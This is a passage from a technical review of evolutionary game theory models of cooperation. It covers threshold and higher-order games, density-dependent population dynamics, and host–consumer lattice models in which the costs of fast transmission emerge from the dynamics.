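*Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* (Czárán, Scheuring and colleagues, 2024) studies a threshold game in which random mixing and group size have separate effects. Many bacteria use quorum sensing, which means they release signal molecules and respond when the concentration indicates that enough other cells are nearby. In the model, groups have nine members, and everyone in a group benefits if at least three cooperate. Defectors never cooperate, unconditional cooperators always do, and sensing cooperators give up a little extra payoff so they can cooperate only when they detect a quorum.

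Czárán and colleagues compared a mean-field model, a "configuration-field" model with random groups of nine in an infinite population, a simulation of the same process with 90,000 individuals, and a lattice simulation. The table shows the results for one set of costs and benefits, including lattice runs with and without strong mixing.

| Model | What it adds | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean field | Every group has the average composition | Defectors alone, or a mixture with unconditional cooperators that small fluctuations destroy |
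| Configuration field | Random groups of nine differ in composition | Defectors alone, or a stable mixture with sensing cooperators, depending on the start |
| Non-spatial simulation | Finite population | The same, with random fluctuations |
| Lattice, strong mixing | Competitors are neighbours, so their groups overlap | Defectors take over |
| Lattice, no mixing | Relatives stay close together | Sensing cooperators coexist with defectors |

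The step from the mean-field model to the configuration-field model does not add spatial structure. If 30% of cells cooperate, an average group contains 2.7 cooperators, which is below the threshold of three, but 54% of random groups contain three or more. Sensing is useless if all groups are alike, but it helps when groups differ and a cell cannot otherwise tell which kind it is in. With linear returns, this variation between groups would not change the average payoffs.

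Making competitors neighbours then hurts cooperators, for the same reason as in Takiguchi and Nemoto's mean-field calculation. When groups form at random, a cooperator's group has on average one more cooperator than a defector's, because it includes the cooperator itself. That difference disappears if the two belong to each other's groups. Limited movement, however, helps cooperators by clustering them. Czárán and colleagues found that the configuration-field model often gives similar results to a lattice model with little movement, because these two effects of space partly cancel. Agreement between the two models is therefore weak evidence that space does not matter.

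Higher thresholds could also help cooperators. In a larger set of lattice simulations with mutation, unconditional cooperators often eliminated defectors when the threshold was close to six and cells moved little. Cooperation disappeared at thresholds of seven or above.

### Do group effects require groups?

In *Explosive cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks*, Civilini, Sadekar and colleagues (2023) mixed two-player and three-player prisoner's dilemmas on random hypergraphs, networks whose links can join more than two players. Their simulations had 1,000 players, with T = 1.5 and S = −0.5. In the three-player games, a player gains by cooperating only if exactly one of the other two cooperates, as in the threshold example above. In one set of runs, that gain was 2.5.

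With these payoffs, cooperators can survive only if more than a third of the games have three players. At that point, the stable share of cooperators jumps from zero to a half, which Civilini and colleagues call an explosive transition. If half of the games have three players, the payoff difference is exactly half of 6x(1 − x) − 1, so the critical mass is again 21% and the stable share 79%. The mean-field predictions closely matched the simulations, so random mixing is a good approximation here, but a model with only the two-player games would fail.

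Civilini and colleagues presented group interactions as a new explanation for the survival of cooperation. *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas* (Villegas and Meloni, 2026) reproduced both the explosive transition and the critical mass without three-player events. In its model, two cooperators that meet leave behind a short-lived memory, and a defector that encounters this memory can become a cooperator. The density of these memories settles at x², so the conversion rate depends on two cooperators and a defector even though the three never meet at once. Two other kinds of memory turn cooperators into defectors. Simulations of this model and of the three-player game gave the same critical mass, within random fluctuations.

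Villegas and Meloni chose the rates to make the balance points of the two models coincide, so the agreement shows that a pairwise mechanism is possible but not that it is common. Since a pairwise mechanism is possible, observing a critical mass or a sudden jump in cooperation in a real population does not prove that individuals interact in groups. *Evolving synergetic interactions* describes another pairwise mechanism, in which some sets of partners stay together longer than others and so accumulate more payoff.

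Neither result justifies replacing a group game with an ordinary two-player game. Without memory, the payoff difference is still a straight line. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) points out more generally that adding variables may make a model reducible to pairs, but the model's complexity then moves into those variables. *When higher-order interactions matter* (Arenas, Battiston and Gabrielli, 2026) adds that a reduced model can locate a transition correctly and still give the wrong path towards it, or lose information about group membership that can affect behaviour. *Drivers of cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks* (Sadekar, Civilini and colleagues, 2025) lets players choose different strategies in groups of different sizes, and finds that cooperation can increase when smaller groups are nested inside larger ones.

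Villegas and Meloni also compared two games on a triangular lattice. In one, players met in pairs along the links, and in the other, every interaction was a three-player game on a triangle. They varied S, the payoff of a cooperator whose co-players all defect, to find the value at which cooperators die out, and then measured how the descendants of a single cooperator spread at that value.

| | Mean field | Two-player lattice game | Three-player lattice game |
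|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction threshold, S | 0 | 0.0375 | 0.262 |
| Survival exponent, δ | 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Growth exponent, θ | 0 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Both lattice games have the exponents of directed percolation, within error margins. In *Is higher-order physics different?* (2026), Villegas and Meloni argue that the number of participants does not determine the universality class unless the group interaction introduces something that persists at large scales, such as a new symmetry or conservation law.

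The thresholds, however, differ by a factor of seven. At S = 0.1, cooperators survive in the mean-field approximation and in the two-player lattice game but die out in the three-player one. A two-player model can therefore predict how cooperation disappears near the threshold but be wrong about whether it survives. The number of players may not explain the whole gap, because the three-player game also imposed a penalty of 0.25 on cooperators when exactly one co-player cooperated.

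Villegas and Meloni tested only gradual extinction on the lattice. They studied the explosive transition and the critical mass in well-mixed populations and on random hypergraphs, where regions dominated by different strategies cannot form as they do on a lattice. In the stag hunt, moving boundaries between such regions can make the starting share irrelevant, and they could also make the critical mass irrelevant in a three-player game. These lattice models also keep every site occupied, so group sizes stay fixed, whereas they would vary if population density could change.

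## What changes when a population can grow, shrink and move?

When population size can change, a strategy affects the number of individuals as well as its own share of the population. A strategy can then spread while driving the whole population to extinction, or keep rivals out by leaving them too little space to breed. Chance and movement also matter more, because sparse populations contain isolated individuals and small populations are easier to invade.

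### What a constant size hides

The replicator equation depends only on payoff differences, and the Moran process pairs every birth with a death. Neither can therefore show a population of cooperators outgrowing a population of defectors, even though the cooperators earn b − c each and the defectors earn nothing. Constable, Rogers and colleagues (2016), in *Demographic noise can reverse the direction of deterministic selection*, object that in such models a fitter type cannot be more abundant on its own than a less fit one.

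Once size can vary, a modeller has to decide how payoffs enter the birth and death rates. One method treats the payoff as a net birth rate, which may be negative, and adds deaths from crowding. If u and v are the densities of two strategies with average payoffs f_u and f_v, then

du/dt = u[f_u − κ(u + v)] and dv/dt = v[f_v − κ(u + v)],

where κ is the strength of crowding. Crowding affects both strategies equally, so their shares follow the ordinary replicator equation. The total density moves towards the average payoff divided by κ, and the population dies out if the average payoff stays negative.

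Another method makes births depend on empty space. In EvoLudo's *Evolutionary Games and Population Dynamics*, an individual with payoff f multiplies at the rate z(g + f) − d, where z is the empty fraction of the habitat, g is a baseline birth rate and d is the death rate. Adjusting d continuously to keep the density constant reduces the model to the replicator equation.

In both versions, density can change only the speed of selection, unless the payoffs depend on density. Density can also change the direction of selection if costs and benefits affect different rates, as they do in the next model.

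### Volunteers who leave no room

Stacey studied a volunteer's dilemma in which groups of G players form at random, with G at least 3. Every volunteer pays a cost c. If all G players volunteer, each gains a benefit b, but a single slacker deprives the whole group of it. The cost adds to the death rate, because volunteers pay it whether or not they find room to reproduce. The benefit adds to the birth rate. With v for the density of volunteers and s for the density of slackers,

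dv/dt = −(d + c)v + [g + b(v/(v + s))^(G−1)] v(1 − v − s)

ds/dt = −ds + gs(1 − v − s).

The factor 1 − v − s is the empty fraction of the habitat, and (v/(v + s))^(G−1) is the chance that all of a volunteer's partners also volunteer.

A population of only slackers settles at a density of 1 − d/g, the habitat's carrying capacity for them. A population of only volunteers settles at 1 − (d + c)/(g + b). With d = 0.1, g = 0.5, b = 0.5 and c = 0.05, the density is 0.80 for slackers and 0.85 for volunteers.

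A few individuals of either type cannot invade a population of the other. Slackers need 20% of the habitat to be empty to replace themselves, and volunteers leave only 15% empty, so rare slackers decline at a rate of 0.025 per head. Rare volunteers among slackers almost never find a complete group, so volunteering harms them and brings almost no benefit, and they decline at a rate of 0.05.

Volunteers can keep slackers out if b/c > g/d, which holds here because 10 > 5. This condition doesn't depend on group size or on relatives clustering together, but group size does affect how many volunteers are needed at the start. The two strategies have an unstable equilibrium at a total density of 0.80, where volunteers make up 71% of the population if groups have three members and 93% if they have ten.

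The share of volunteers needed for them to grow faster than slackers also depends on density. Volunteers grow faster when the benefit, times the chance of a complete group, times the empty fraction, exceeds c. With groups of three and a density of 0.5, this requires only 45% volunteers. Above a density of 0.9, slackers grow faster in any mixture. A disaster that kills both types at random can therefore give volunteers a temporary advantage by lowering density, an effect that an equation tracking only shares cannot represent.

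The result depends on slackers getting nothing from volunteers. Stacey also put a prisoner's dilemma into the same equations, so that defectors collect the benefit too. A rare defector among settled cooperators then has as many offspring as they do but avoids the cost c, so it multiplies at rate c. With one partner each and the same numbers as before, defectors take over and the density falls from 0.85 to 0.80.

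Stacey also simulated volunteers and slackers on a square lattice with empty sites, where offspring need an empty neighbouring site. With d = 0.1, the descendants of a single slacker lasted 500 generations in more than a tenth of runs only when g exceeded 0.15, whereas under the mean-field equations g > d is enough. When both types started at 5% of sites and g was 0.2, volunteers came out ahead once b/c passed about 1.75. Under the mean-field equations, b/c must be at least 2, and higher still when the two types start in equal numbers. Space may not explain the whole difference, because volunteers on the lattice received the benefit when just two of their four neighbours volunteered.

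### Isolated doves

Durrett and Levin (1994), in *The importance of being discrete (and spatial)*, compared four ways of modelling the same interaction:

- **Ordinary differential equations** treat the population as well mixed.
- **Patch models** divide separate individuals into groups, with migration between all groups alike.
- **Reaction–diffusion equations** describe smooth densities that spread through space.
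- **Interacting particle systems** place separate individuals on a grid.

Their example was a hawk–dove game in which payoffs act as net birth rates and crowding causes deaths. *Stochastic Spatial Models* (Durrett, 1999) gives a set of payoffs for each of the three cases below. The reaction–diffusion column refers to the mean-field equations with diffusion added.

| Hawk's payoff against a hawk, a dove | Dove's payoff against a hawk, a dove | Ordinary equations | Patches | Reaction–diffusion | Particles on a grid |
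|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.3 | Coexistence | Coexistence | Coexistence | Coexistence |
| 0.7, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.8 | Start decides | Start decides | One winner | One winner |
| −0.6, 0.9 | −0.9, 0.7 | Both die out | Both persist | Both die out | Both persist |

Space causes the disagreement in the middle row. In the ordinary equations, hawks win if they start above 57%. In the two models with explicit space, the stronger type spreads outward from one region and wins regardless of the starting shares, as in the stag hunt on an infinite lattice. Patch models, like the island model, don't have this kind of advancing front.

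The last row is a prisoner's dilemma with doves as the cooperators, and discreteness causes the disagreement there. Hawks always do better than doves, but a population of only hawks has a negative birth rate. In the ordinary equations, the hawks' share rises towards 100% and the population then shrinks to zero.

Suppose such a collapse has left 0.02 individuals per site, nine tenths of them hawks. The equations describe the population as a smooth density, so even when it is this sparse, every dove faces 90% hawks and gets a payoff of −0.74. In the particle model, a dove interacts only within a square of 25 sites, which contains 0.45 hawks on average. If the survivors are randomly distributed, 64% of doves have no hawk within reach and multiply at a rate of 0.7.

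In the simulations that Durrett describes, isolated doves start new colonies, which grow until they meet surviving hawks. The hawks multiply, the colony collapses and the cycle repeats. Total numbers swing widely on a 50 × 50 grid and much less on a 150 × 150 grid, where different regions are at different stages of the cycle. Long-run coexistence in this case was conjectured but not proved. Ten years later, Durrett's *Coexistence in Stochastic Spatial Models* (2009) still listed nine open problems in this line of work, most of them from the 1990s.

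Continuous equations can include the effect if the modeller derives them from the individuals' behaviour. Durrett and Levin show that reaction–diffusion equations derived as the limit of a particle system can behave differently from mean-field equations with added diffusion terms. When individuals mix very fast, neighbouring sites become independent, but the composition of each neighbourhood is still random. The limiting equations average growth rates over those neighbourhoods, much as the configuration-field model of bacteria averaged over random groups.

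### When defectors thin out the population

In the public goods game, a contributor gets back r/G of their contribution, where r is the multiplication factor and G is the group size, so contributing raises their own payoff if G is less than r. *Evolutionary games and population dynamics* (Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli, 2006) makes group size depend on population density. The model forms each group by sampling a fixed number of sites, and the individuals at those sites play the game unless there is only one. Payoffs add to the birth rate, and births need empty space.

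This creates a feedback in a well-mixed population:

1. In a dense population, groups are large and defectors earn more than cooperators, so defectors spread.
2. Fewer contributions lower everyone's payoff. Births no longer make up for deaths, and the population thins out.
3. Groups become smaller, and each contributor gets back a larger part of its own contribution.
4. Once the return exceeds the cost on average, cooperators earn more than defectors. Their share rises, and the population recovers until groups are large again.

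When groups are drawn from eight sites, with r = 5 and a contribution of 1, contributing loses 0.31 on average if 90% of sites are occupied. It breaks even at about 62% occupancy and gains 0.42 at 40%. Any steady coexistence must therefore have a density of about 62%, whatever the birth and death rates. If r is 2 or less, contributing never produces a net gain, because even in a group of two, a contribution returns no more than 1 to the individual who made it.

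If the baseline birth rate is below the death rate, defectors cannot survive alone, so the population dies out unless cooperators rebound in time. With eight sites and r = 5, Hauert and colleagues found stable coexistence from most starting points, but populations that started very sparse or with very many defectors died out. At r = 2.3, all populations died out. As r falls from 5 to 2.3, the steady state becomes unstable at r ≈ 2.77. In a correction to their original analysis, Hauert and colleagues added that cooperators and defectors can coexist in lasting cycles just below this value. These cycles occur only in a tiny range of r, so the feedback usually leads to a steady mixture or to extinction.

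The mechanism needs no clustering because cooperators in small groups benefit from their own contributions. It would not help in a donation game, where donors get nothing back from their own donations however small the group is. Consistent with this, Zhang and Hui (2011) found in *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback and the Invasion of Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma Games* that high mortality can help cooperators invade in a prisoner's dilemma with changing density, but only if cooperators meet one another more often than they would by chance.

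Changing the neighbourhood size can also move a growing population from one equilibrium to another. Kimmel, Gerlee and colleagues (2019) found this in *Neighborhood size-effects shape growing population dynamics in evolutionary public goods games*, using a model in which contributions have increasing returns when cooperation is low and diminishing returns when it is high. Because of hysteresis, reversing the change did not necessarily return the population to its original equilibrium.

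### Patterns made by movement

In 2009 Joe Wakano, Martin Nowak and Christoph Hauert used reaction–diffusion equations to extend the ecological public goods game to space. Their work and its successors showed that fast random movement by defectors can create Turing patterns and promote cooperation, according to *Pattern Formation in Agent-Based and PDE Models for Evolutionary Games* (Yao, Xu and Cooney, 2025). A Turing pattern forms when a mixture that would be stable if kept evenly mixed breaks up into patches because its components spread at different speeds.

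Suppose one spot happens to have slightly more cooperators than its surroundings. Both cooperators and defectors have more offspring there. Slow-moving cooperators stay and become more numerous, while fast-moving defectors spread out and keep cooperation low nearby. If defectors moved as slowly as cooperators, they would accumulate at the spot and exploit the cooperators until the difference vanished. Spatial structure thus develops from uniform conditions, whereas in earlier lattice models the modeller fixed the pattern of occupied sites in advance.

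Yao and colleagues examined whether such patterns also form when individuals move towards higher payoffs. Their players live in a line of patches and play a hawk–dove game within each patch. Two doves share a resource worth V, a hawk takes all of it from a dove, and two hawks fight at a cost C that exceeds V. With V = 1 and C = 2, a well-mixed population settles at half hawks, with an average payoff of 0.25. Doves alone would earn 0.5 each and would be twice as numerous, because density in this model is proportional to payoff.

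One study simulated individual births, deaths and moves on a line, and also derived partial differential equations for the densities by treating the line as continuous. The two approaches agreed when movement was purely random. Patterns can form when hawks move faster than doves, and further increases in hawk mobility raise both the population size and the average payoff of each strategy.

The approaches diverged when individuals chose between neighbouring patches according to payoff. In the simulations, patterns formed if doves were better than hawks at moving towards higher payoffs, but the population was smaller and earned less than a well-mixed one.

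The continuous equations broke down when hawks and doves had equal random mobility and doves followed payoffs strongly enough. A dove earns more where doves are common, so doves that follow payoffs gather where doves are already common. Random movement smooths out these concentrations. Both effects are stronger for narrower ripples in density, so if gathering outweighs smoothing, the narrowest ripples grow fastest. The equations have no smallest distance, so they predict infinitely fine patterns, which no real population could form. The simulations avoid this because each patch has a definite size.

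Yao and colleagues obtained patterns of finite width by giving hawks greater random mobility, or by letting individuals respond to payoffs over a distance instead of at a single point. Deriving a continuous model from individual behaviour therefore does not guarantee that it will behave sensibly. The model also has to include the distance over which individuals sense their surroundings.

### When chance reverses selection

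Fluctuations in population size can favour a strategy that differential equations predict will always lose. In the model by Constable and colleagues, producers release a reusable substance that helps any individual reproduce, such as an enzyme that digests food outside the cell. Non-producers don't make the substance, so their baseline birth rate is slightly higher. Without random fluctuations, non-producers always take over and leave a smaller population.

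Let N₁ be the average size of a population of producers alone, and N₂ that of non-producers alone. If production doesn't reduce fitness, a single non-producer takes over a population of producers with probability 1/N₁, and a single producer takes over a population of non-producers with probability 1/N₂, as is usual for neutral mutants. Producers have an advantage because N₁ is larger than N₂. For example, if N₁ is 200 and N₂ is 100, the non-producer's probability is 0.5% and the producer's is 1%. A model with a constant population size removes this advantage because it makes N₁ and N₂ equal.

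Now let production reduce the baseline birth rate by a fraction c. The formula that Constable and colleagues derived can be rewritten in terms of the two population sizes at zero cost. Producers remain the better invaders if

c < ln(N₁/N₂)/N₂.

In the example, this allows a cost of up to 0.7%, but only 0.007% if both populations are 100 times as large, so the effect is negligible in a large well-mixed culture. The derivation assumes fairly large populations, even though the effect is strongest in small ones. Still, simulations of individual events matched the predicted trade-off well.

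Constable and colleagues considered a grid of many small patches, with migration so rare that one type takes over a patch before the next migrant arrives. The limit on population size then applies to each patch rather than to the total, so the whole population can be very large. Producers also have a further advantage, because their patches hold more individuals and send out more migrants. This doubles the highest cost that producers can bear, to 1.4% in the example.

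In a simulation of 10,000 patches with a cost of 2%, producers steadily became more common, while the same model without chance events predicted their extinction. The total numbers followed a smooth curve because random differences between patches averaged out, so a smooth curve for a whole population doesn't show that chance is unimportant within it. Producers lose their advantage if individuals move so quickly that the patches act as one large population, or if the substance spreads so far that non-producing patches share it.

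### Payoffs are still inputs

In all the games above, the modeller chooses the values of b, c, r, V and C, although density can determine how many players share a benefit or whether there is room for the offspring that benefit makes possible. Stacey says this explicitly about the volunteer's dilemma and calls this style of modelling complementary to the host–consumer model.

The model by Constable and colleagues comes closest to an exception. It has no payoff matrix, and the benefit of production depends on how much of the substance is present, how quickly it decays and how often individuals encounter it. But the fitness that producers lose by making the substance and the number of extra births per encounter are still parameters.

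## What does it mean for costs and benefits to emerge?

Unlike the games above, the host–consumer model has no parameters for benefit or cost. The modeller sets only rates of birth, death and spread. Whether a trait is advantageous depends on how individuals with it affect their surroundings over many generations. For example, consumers that spread quickly always have more offspring at first, but they can leave their descendants without hosts.

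### What the modeller chooses

Stacey and colleagues drew this contrast in 2011, and Stacey repeated it in his 2015 thesis. They describe benefits and costs in host–consumer models as "emergent properties which depend on interactions over many generations".

Fixed and emergent payoffs differ in how the value of a single act is set, not in whether a strategy's average payoff depends on the dynamics. In a donation game on a lattice, a cooperator's average payoff depends on how many of its neighbours cooperate, which changes over time, but the benefit b and cost c of each cooperative act stay the same. In the host–consumer model, no rule makes fast spread costly, so any cost results from the dynamics.

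| | Fixed-payoff game | Host–consumer model |
|---|---|---|
| What the modeller chooses | Benefit b, cost c, update rule, network | Host growth g, consumer death v, how transmissibility τ mutates, lattice |
| Immediate effect of the trait | A payoff | The number of nearby hosts that a consumer spreads into |
| Cost | c, paid at each interaction | Fewer hosts near the consumer's descendants |
| Benefit | b, received at each interaction | More offspring now from fast spread, or more hosts left for later from slow spread |
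| Population size | Usually constant | Results from births and deaths |
| Population structure | Usually a fixed network | Patches of hosts that form, split and vanish on a fixed lattice |

Emergent costs still depend on the modeller's assumptions. If hosts could spread across the whole lattice instead of only to the next site, fast consumers would do less damage to their own descendants. The modeller chooses rules such as how far hosts can spread, but not how large the resulting cost is or whether it outweighs the benefit. This is consistent with Stacey's view that the two styles are complementary, since researchers can use a game to work out the consequences of a known benefit and cost, and a host–consumer model to find out where they come from.

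### The rules

Each site on a square lattice is empty, holds a host or holds a consumer. At every time step, all sites change together according to these rules:

1. **Host growth.** Each host spreads into each neighbouring empty site with probability g. An empty site with n neighbouring hosts therefore fills with probability 1 − (1 − g)ⁿ.
2. **Consumption.** Each consumer spreads into each neighbouring host with probability τ. A host with m neighbouring consumers therefore turns into a consumer with probability 1 − (1 − τ)ᵐ.
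3. **Consumer death.** Each consumer dies with probability v and leaves an empty site.

Hosts die only when consumers spread into them, and consumers can't enter empty sites. With g = 0.1, an empty site between two hosts has a 19% chance of filling in one step. With τ = 0.33, a host between two consumers has a 55% chance of turning into a consumer. With v = 0.2, a consumer lives for five steps on average.

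To study evolution, modellers let each consumer inherit its parent's τ, with some chance of a small mutation up or down. In the main simulations by Stacey and colleagues, that chance was 0.255 and each mutation changed τ by 0.005. Death does not depend on τ, so a consumer that spreads faster does not die sooner.

The word "consumer" covers several kinds of organism. A consumer site can represent an infected individual, with v as the chance that the infection kills it, or a patch of ground with both plants and herbivores. Stacey and colleagues also mention the Amazon molly, an all-female fish that reproduces asexually but needs sperm from males of related species. It outcompetes the species that supply those males, so it can deplete a resource it needs.

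Tainaka introduced a lattice model of this kind in 1988, according to *Mean Field Approximation To a Spatial Host-Pathogen Model* (de Aguiar, Rauch and Bar-Yam, 2003). Comins, Hassell and May brought it into epidemiology in 1992, and Satulovsky and Tomé analysed a similar predator–prey model in 1994. In *The Evolution of Parasite Virulence and Transmission Rate* (2000), Haraguchi and Sasaki studied how parasites evolve when they spread by local contact instead of complete mixing. Rauch, Sayama and Bar-Yam used the same rules as Stacey's simulations in two further studies, *Relationship between Measures of Fitness and Time Scale in Evolution* (2002) and *Dynamics and genealogy of strains in spatially extended host pathogen models* (2003). Both found that intermediate transmissibility wins in the long run.

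The order of updating seems to matter little here, though it mattered a lot in Huberman and Glance's lattice game. Rauch and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that the dynamics are much the same when sites update one at a time.

### Invasion, depletion and recolonisation

Stacey illustrates the dynamics with a 250 × 250 lattice that starts full of hosts, apart from a single consumer in the centre. The settings are g = 0.1, v = 0.2 and τ = 0.33.

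The consumer first spreads into the hosts around it. In each step it has a 33% chance (τ) of entering a given neighbouring host and a 20% chance (v) of dying. Its chance of entering that host during its life is τ/(τ + v − τv), or 71%, so a consumer with hosts on all four sides has 2.8 offspring on average. Those offspring find new hosts only on their outer sides, and the consumers advance as an expanding ring.

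Behind the front, consumers have few hosts left to enter, and they die where they are, leaving empty ground. Some hosts survive by luck and start to recolonise the gaps. An empty site beside a single host takes ten steps on average to fill, twice as long as a consumer lives. Once a patch has grown back, consumers from a neighbouring area can reach it and the cycle repeats. In images taken every 100 generations, the ring gives way to a shifting patchwork of hosts, consumers and empty ground, although the lattice is uniform.

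The cost of fast spread arises in this cycle. A host beside one consumer has a 29% chance of escaping it at τ = 0.33, but only a 5% chance at τ = 0.8. A fast lineage therefore leaves fewer surviving hosts to refill the area, and its own descendants are the consumers most likely to be living there.

### Transmissibility settles in between

In a well-mixed population, hosts are equally scarce for every consumer, whichever lineage made them scarce. Using h, y and e for the shares of sites that hold hosts, hold consumers and are empty, de Aguiar and colleagues derived the mean-field equations

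dh/dt = e[1 − (1 − gh)⁴] − h[1 − (1 − τy)⁴]

dy/dt = h[1 − (1 − τy)⁴] − vy.

Earlier versions used 4τy instead of 1 − (1 − τy)⁴. The older expression counts a host twice if two consumers spread into it at once. If consumers fill half the sites and τ = 1, it gives an impossible probability of 2, while the corrected expression gives 0.94.

In the equations with g = 0.1 and v = 0.2, consumers occupy about 20% of sites at equilibrium if τ = 0.33, but only about 10% if τ = 1. Consumers as a whole would be better off with the lower value. But a rare strain with τ = 0.45 has over a third more offspring than one with τ = 0.33 at any density of hosts, so selection keeps raising τ. In simulations of well-mixed populations, Stacey and colleagues found that the average τ rises towards its maximum of 1. In the corrected equations, however, very similar strains can coexist, because the rarer strain gets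 slightly more than its proportional share of the hosts.

On the lattice, the average instead settles near 0.33, whether it starts above or below that value. Individual strains still vary widely around the average, and the highest and lowest values keep fluctuating.

The average depends on how fast hosts grow and consumers die. The first row of the table shows the result from Stacey and colleagues, and the other rows show two results from Rauch and colleagues. The last column shows a consumer's lifetime chance of entering a given neighbouring host, calculated with the formula.

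| Host growth g | Consumer death v | Evolved τ | Lifetime chance of entering a neighbouring host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 46% |

When consumers die sooner, they evolve to spread faster, and their lifetime chance of entering a given host hardly changes, but that chance falls by more than a third when hosts grow back half as fast. We would expect this pattern if the rate at which hosts grow back limits τ, though three settings are too few to establish a rule.

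Modellers can also obtain an intermediate τ in a well-mixed population by adding a trade-off, such as making strains that spread faster kill their hosts sooner. This is a cost in the fixed-payoff sense, because the modeller sets the steepness of the trade-off. Stacey and colleagues note that such trade-offs are hard to establish in living populations. They also warn that a mild pathogen is not evidence of a trade-off, since the host–consumer model produces moderate spread without one.

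### Too slow or too fast to survive

The mean-field equations also give the lowest τ at which consumers can sustain themselves. When consumers are rare and hosts fill the lattice, each consumer produces 4τ offspring per step and dies with probability v, so consumers increase if τ is above v/4, which is 0.05 when v = 0.2. In the evolving population on the lattice, the lowest τ that Stacey and colleagues saw was about four times this threshold.

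These two numbers don't measure quite the same thing, because a strain that could survive alone may still be eliminated by better competitors in an evolving population. But in simulations, consumers with τ = 0.05 do die out on the lattice. One reason is that a consumer can use each neighbouring host only once unless the site refills. At τ = 0.05, its lifetime chance of entering a given host is 21%, so even a founder with four hosts around it has only about 0.8 offspring on average. Its offspring do worse, because one of their four neighbours is the site they came from.

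To measure survival directly, Stacey placed a single consumer of fixed τ on a lattice full of hosts and recorded how often its descendants lasted 2,000 generations, with 1,000 runs for each value of τ. The survival rate was close to zero at low τ, rose to a plateau and fell back to zero at high τ. Consumers with low τ die out because they do not replace themselves, while those with high τ leave too few hosts behind.

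The upper limit is easiest to understand when hosts never grow back. Below a threshold, a founder's descendants die out and leave a small empty area. Above it, they can spread as a ring that consumes every host it reaches, which is called annular growth. The ring can expand forever on an infinite lattice, but on a finite one it runs out of hosts. If hosts do regrow, they can refill the area inside the ring and sustain the consumers, provided that enough hosts survive the front. The upper limit is therefore a finite-size effect, caused by the limited extent of the lattice. The same limit applies on a smaller scale to a consumer confined to one patch of hosts.

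Very fast consumers can also drive the hosts extinct. *Stochastic spatial models of plant diseases* traces the upper limit on transmission to work by Rand and colleagues in 1995 and disease-driven host extinction to work by Sato and colleagues in 1994. A simple non-spatial model produces neither. In the mean-field equations, consumers decline when hosts become scarce, and any remaining fraction of hosts can then recover. On the lattice, hosts are individuals, and a consumer next to the last one can eliminate it. Evolution does not appear to make consumers that fast, since Rauch and colleagues found that wherever the two can coexist, τ settles below the level that would wipe out the hosts, as long as the lattice is large enough.

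### The link to epidemics

The model resembles two standard epidemic models if hosts stand for susceptible individuals, consumers for infected ones and empty sites for recovered ones. The SIR model (susceptible, infected, recovered), in which recovery brings permanent immunity, corresponds to g = 0, when an empty site stays empty. The SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible), the earlier model of a disease that confers no immunity, roughly corresponds to g = 1, when empty sites refill at the first opportunity.

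The threshold values on the square lattice mentioned earlier, for consumers that live for exactly one step, come from these two limits. They bracket the effect of host regrowth:

| | No regrowth (g = 0) | Immediate regrowth (g = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field approximation | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Random regular graph, k = 4 | About 1/3 | About 0.26 |
| Square lattice | 0.5 | About 0.29 |

Without regrowth, a consumer gets one chance to spread along each link and can never return. Each link therefore carries the infection with probability τ, and the outbreak reaches every site connected to the founder by a chain of links that carry it. This is bond percolation, which has a proven threshold of exactly 0.5 on the square lattice. On a random regular graph, each new consumer has three unused neighbours, so the outbreak can keep growing if 3τ > 1. The square lattice has a higher threshold because short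 loops lead consumers back to sites that others have already used. When hosts refill sites immediately, used sites soon become available again, and all three thresholds are close together.

These thresholds do not apply directly to the simulations with v = 0.2, because consumers there get several chances to spread. A τ of only about 0.17 then gives a consumer a 50% chance of spreading along a given link during its lifetime. This value is only a rough guide to the threshold without regrowth, because a consumer's chances along its four links all depend on how long it lives.

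At intermediate values of g, the model no longer matches epidemic models. Some epidemic models include partial immunity, which lets recovered individuals be reinfected at a fixed, reduced rate. But an empty site becomes available to consumers only after a neighbouring host has spread into it, so its "immunity" lasts longer in a devastated area than beside a healthy patch. Stacey and colleagues report that this difference changes both the shape of the threshold curve and the universality class of the extinction transition.

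The two models also seem to disagree on a random regular graph with immediate regrowth, where Stacey gives a threshold of about 0.26 for consumers and about 1/3 for the SIS model. Part of this gap may come from a difference in units. The pair formula for infections in continuous time also gives 1/3 when k = 4, but that value is a ratio of two rates, whereas τ is a probability per step.

### Patch size sets the limit

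A consumer lineage depends on the hosts within its reach, so the size of host patches limits how fast it can spread without running out of hosts. De Aguiar and colleagues estimated this limit with pair equations for a resident strain and a mutant whose τ is higher by 0.05, using g = 0.05 and v = 0.2. In the equations, the mutant displaces the resident, but the total number of consumers drops sharply before recovering. The drop is deeper when the resident's τ is higher.

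In a real patch, a strain is lost once its density corresponds to less than one consumer. When the resident's τ is 0.2, the resident needs at least 100 sites to survive, but the mutant needs only 45. At τ = 0.5, both need more than about 450 sites. At τ = 0.7, the mutant needs 890 sites and the resident only 780. Small patches can therefore stop τ from rising, even though the pair equations never favour an intermediate value.

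This calculation takes patch size as an input, but in the full model consumers create the patches, and Stacey measured how τ affects them. His first measure was the correlation length, the distance over which the presence of a host makes other hosts more likely. With g = 0.1 and v = 0.2, his fitted curve gives about 2.7 sites at τ = 0.33 and about 8 sites at τ = 0.45. The empty regions between patches widen similarly. A strain with τ = 0.45 that had the lattice to itself would maintain patches about three times as wide as a strain with τ = 0.33 would. If it arises as a mutant among the slower consumers, it has to live in their smaller patches and can exhaust them, so it may spread at first but fail later.

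Because an average length could hide a few very large patches, Stacey also counted the sites in each connected patch. Small patches were by far the most common. The number of patches of a given area was roughly proportional to that area to the power −1.5, up to a cutoff beyond which patches became much rarer. Some patches of up to about 30 sites had no interior, so every host in them was exposed at the edge.

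Stacey then recorded the 99th percentile of patch area. As τ increased, this area first shrank and then grew. It was smallest near the τ that evolved when consumers could mutate, both at v = 0.2 and at v = 0.4. He expected the average evolved τ to be slightly higher than the τ that minimized the area, because fast lineages can flourish for a while before they collapse.

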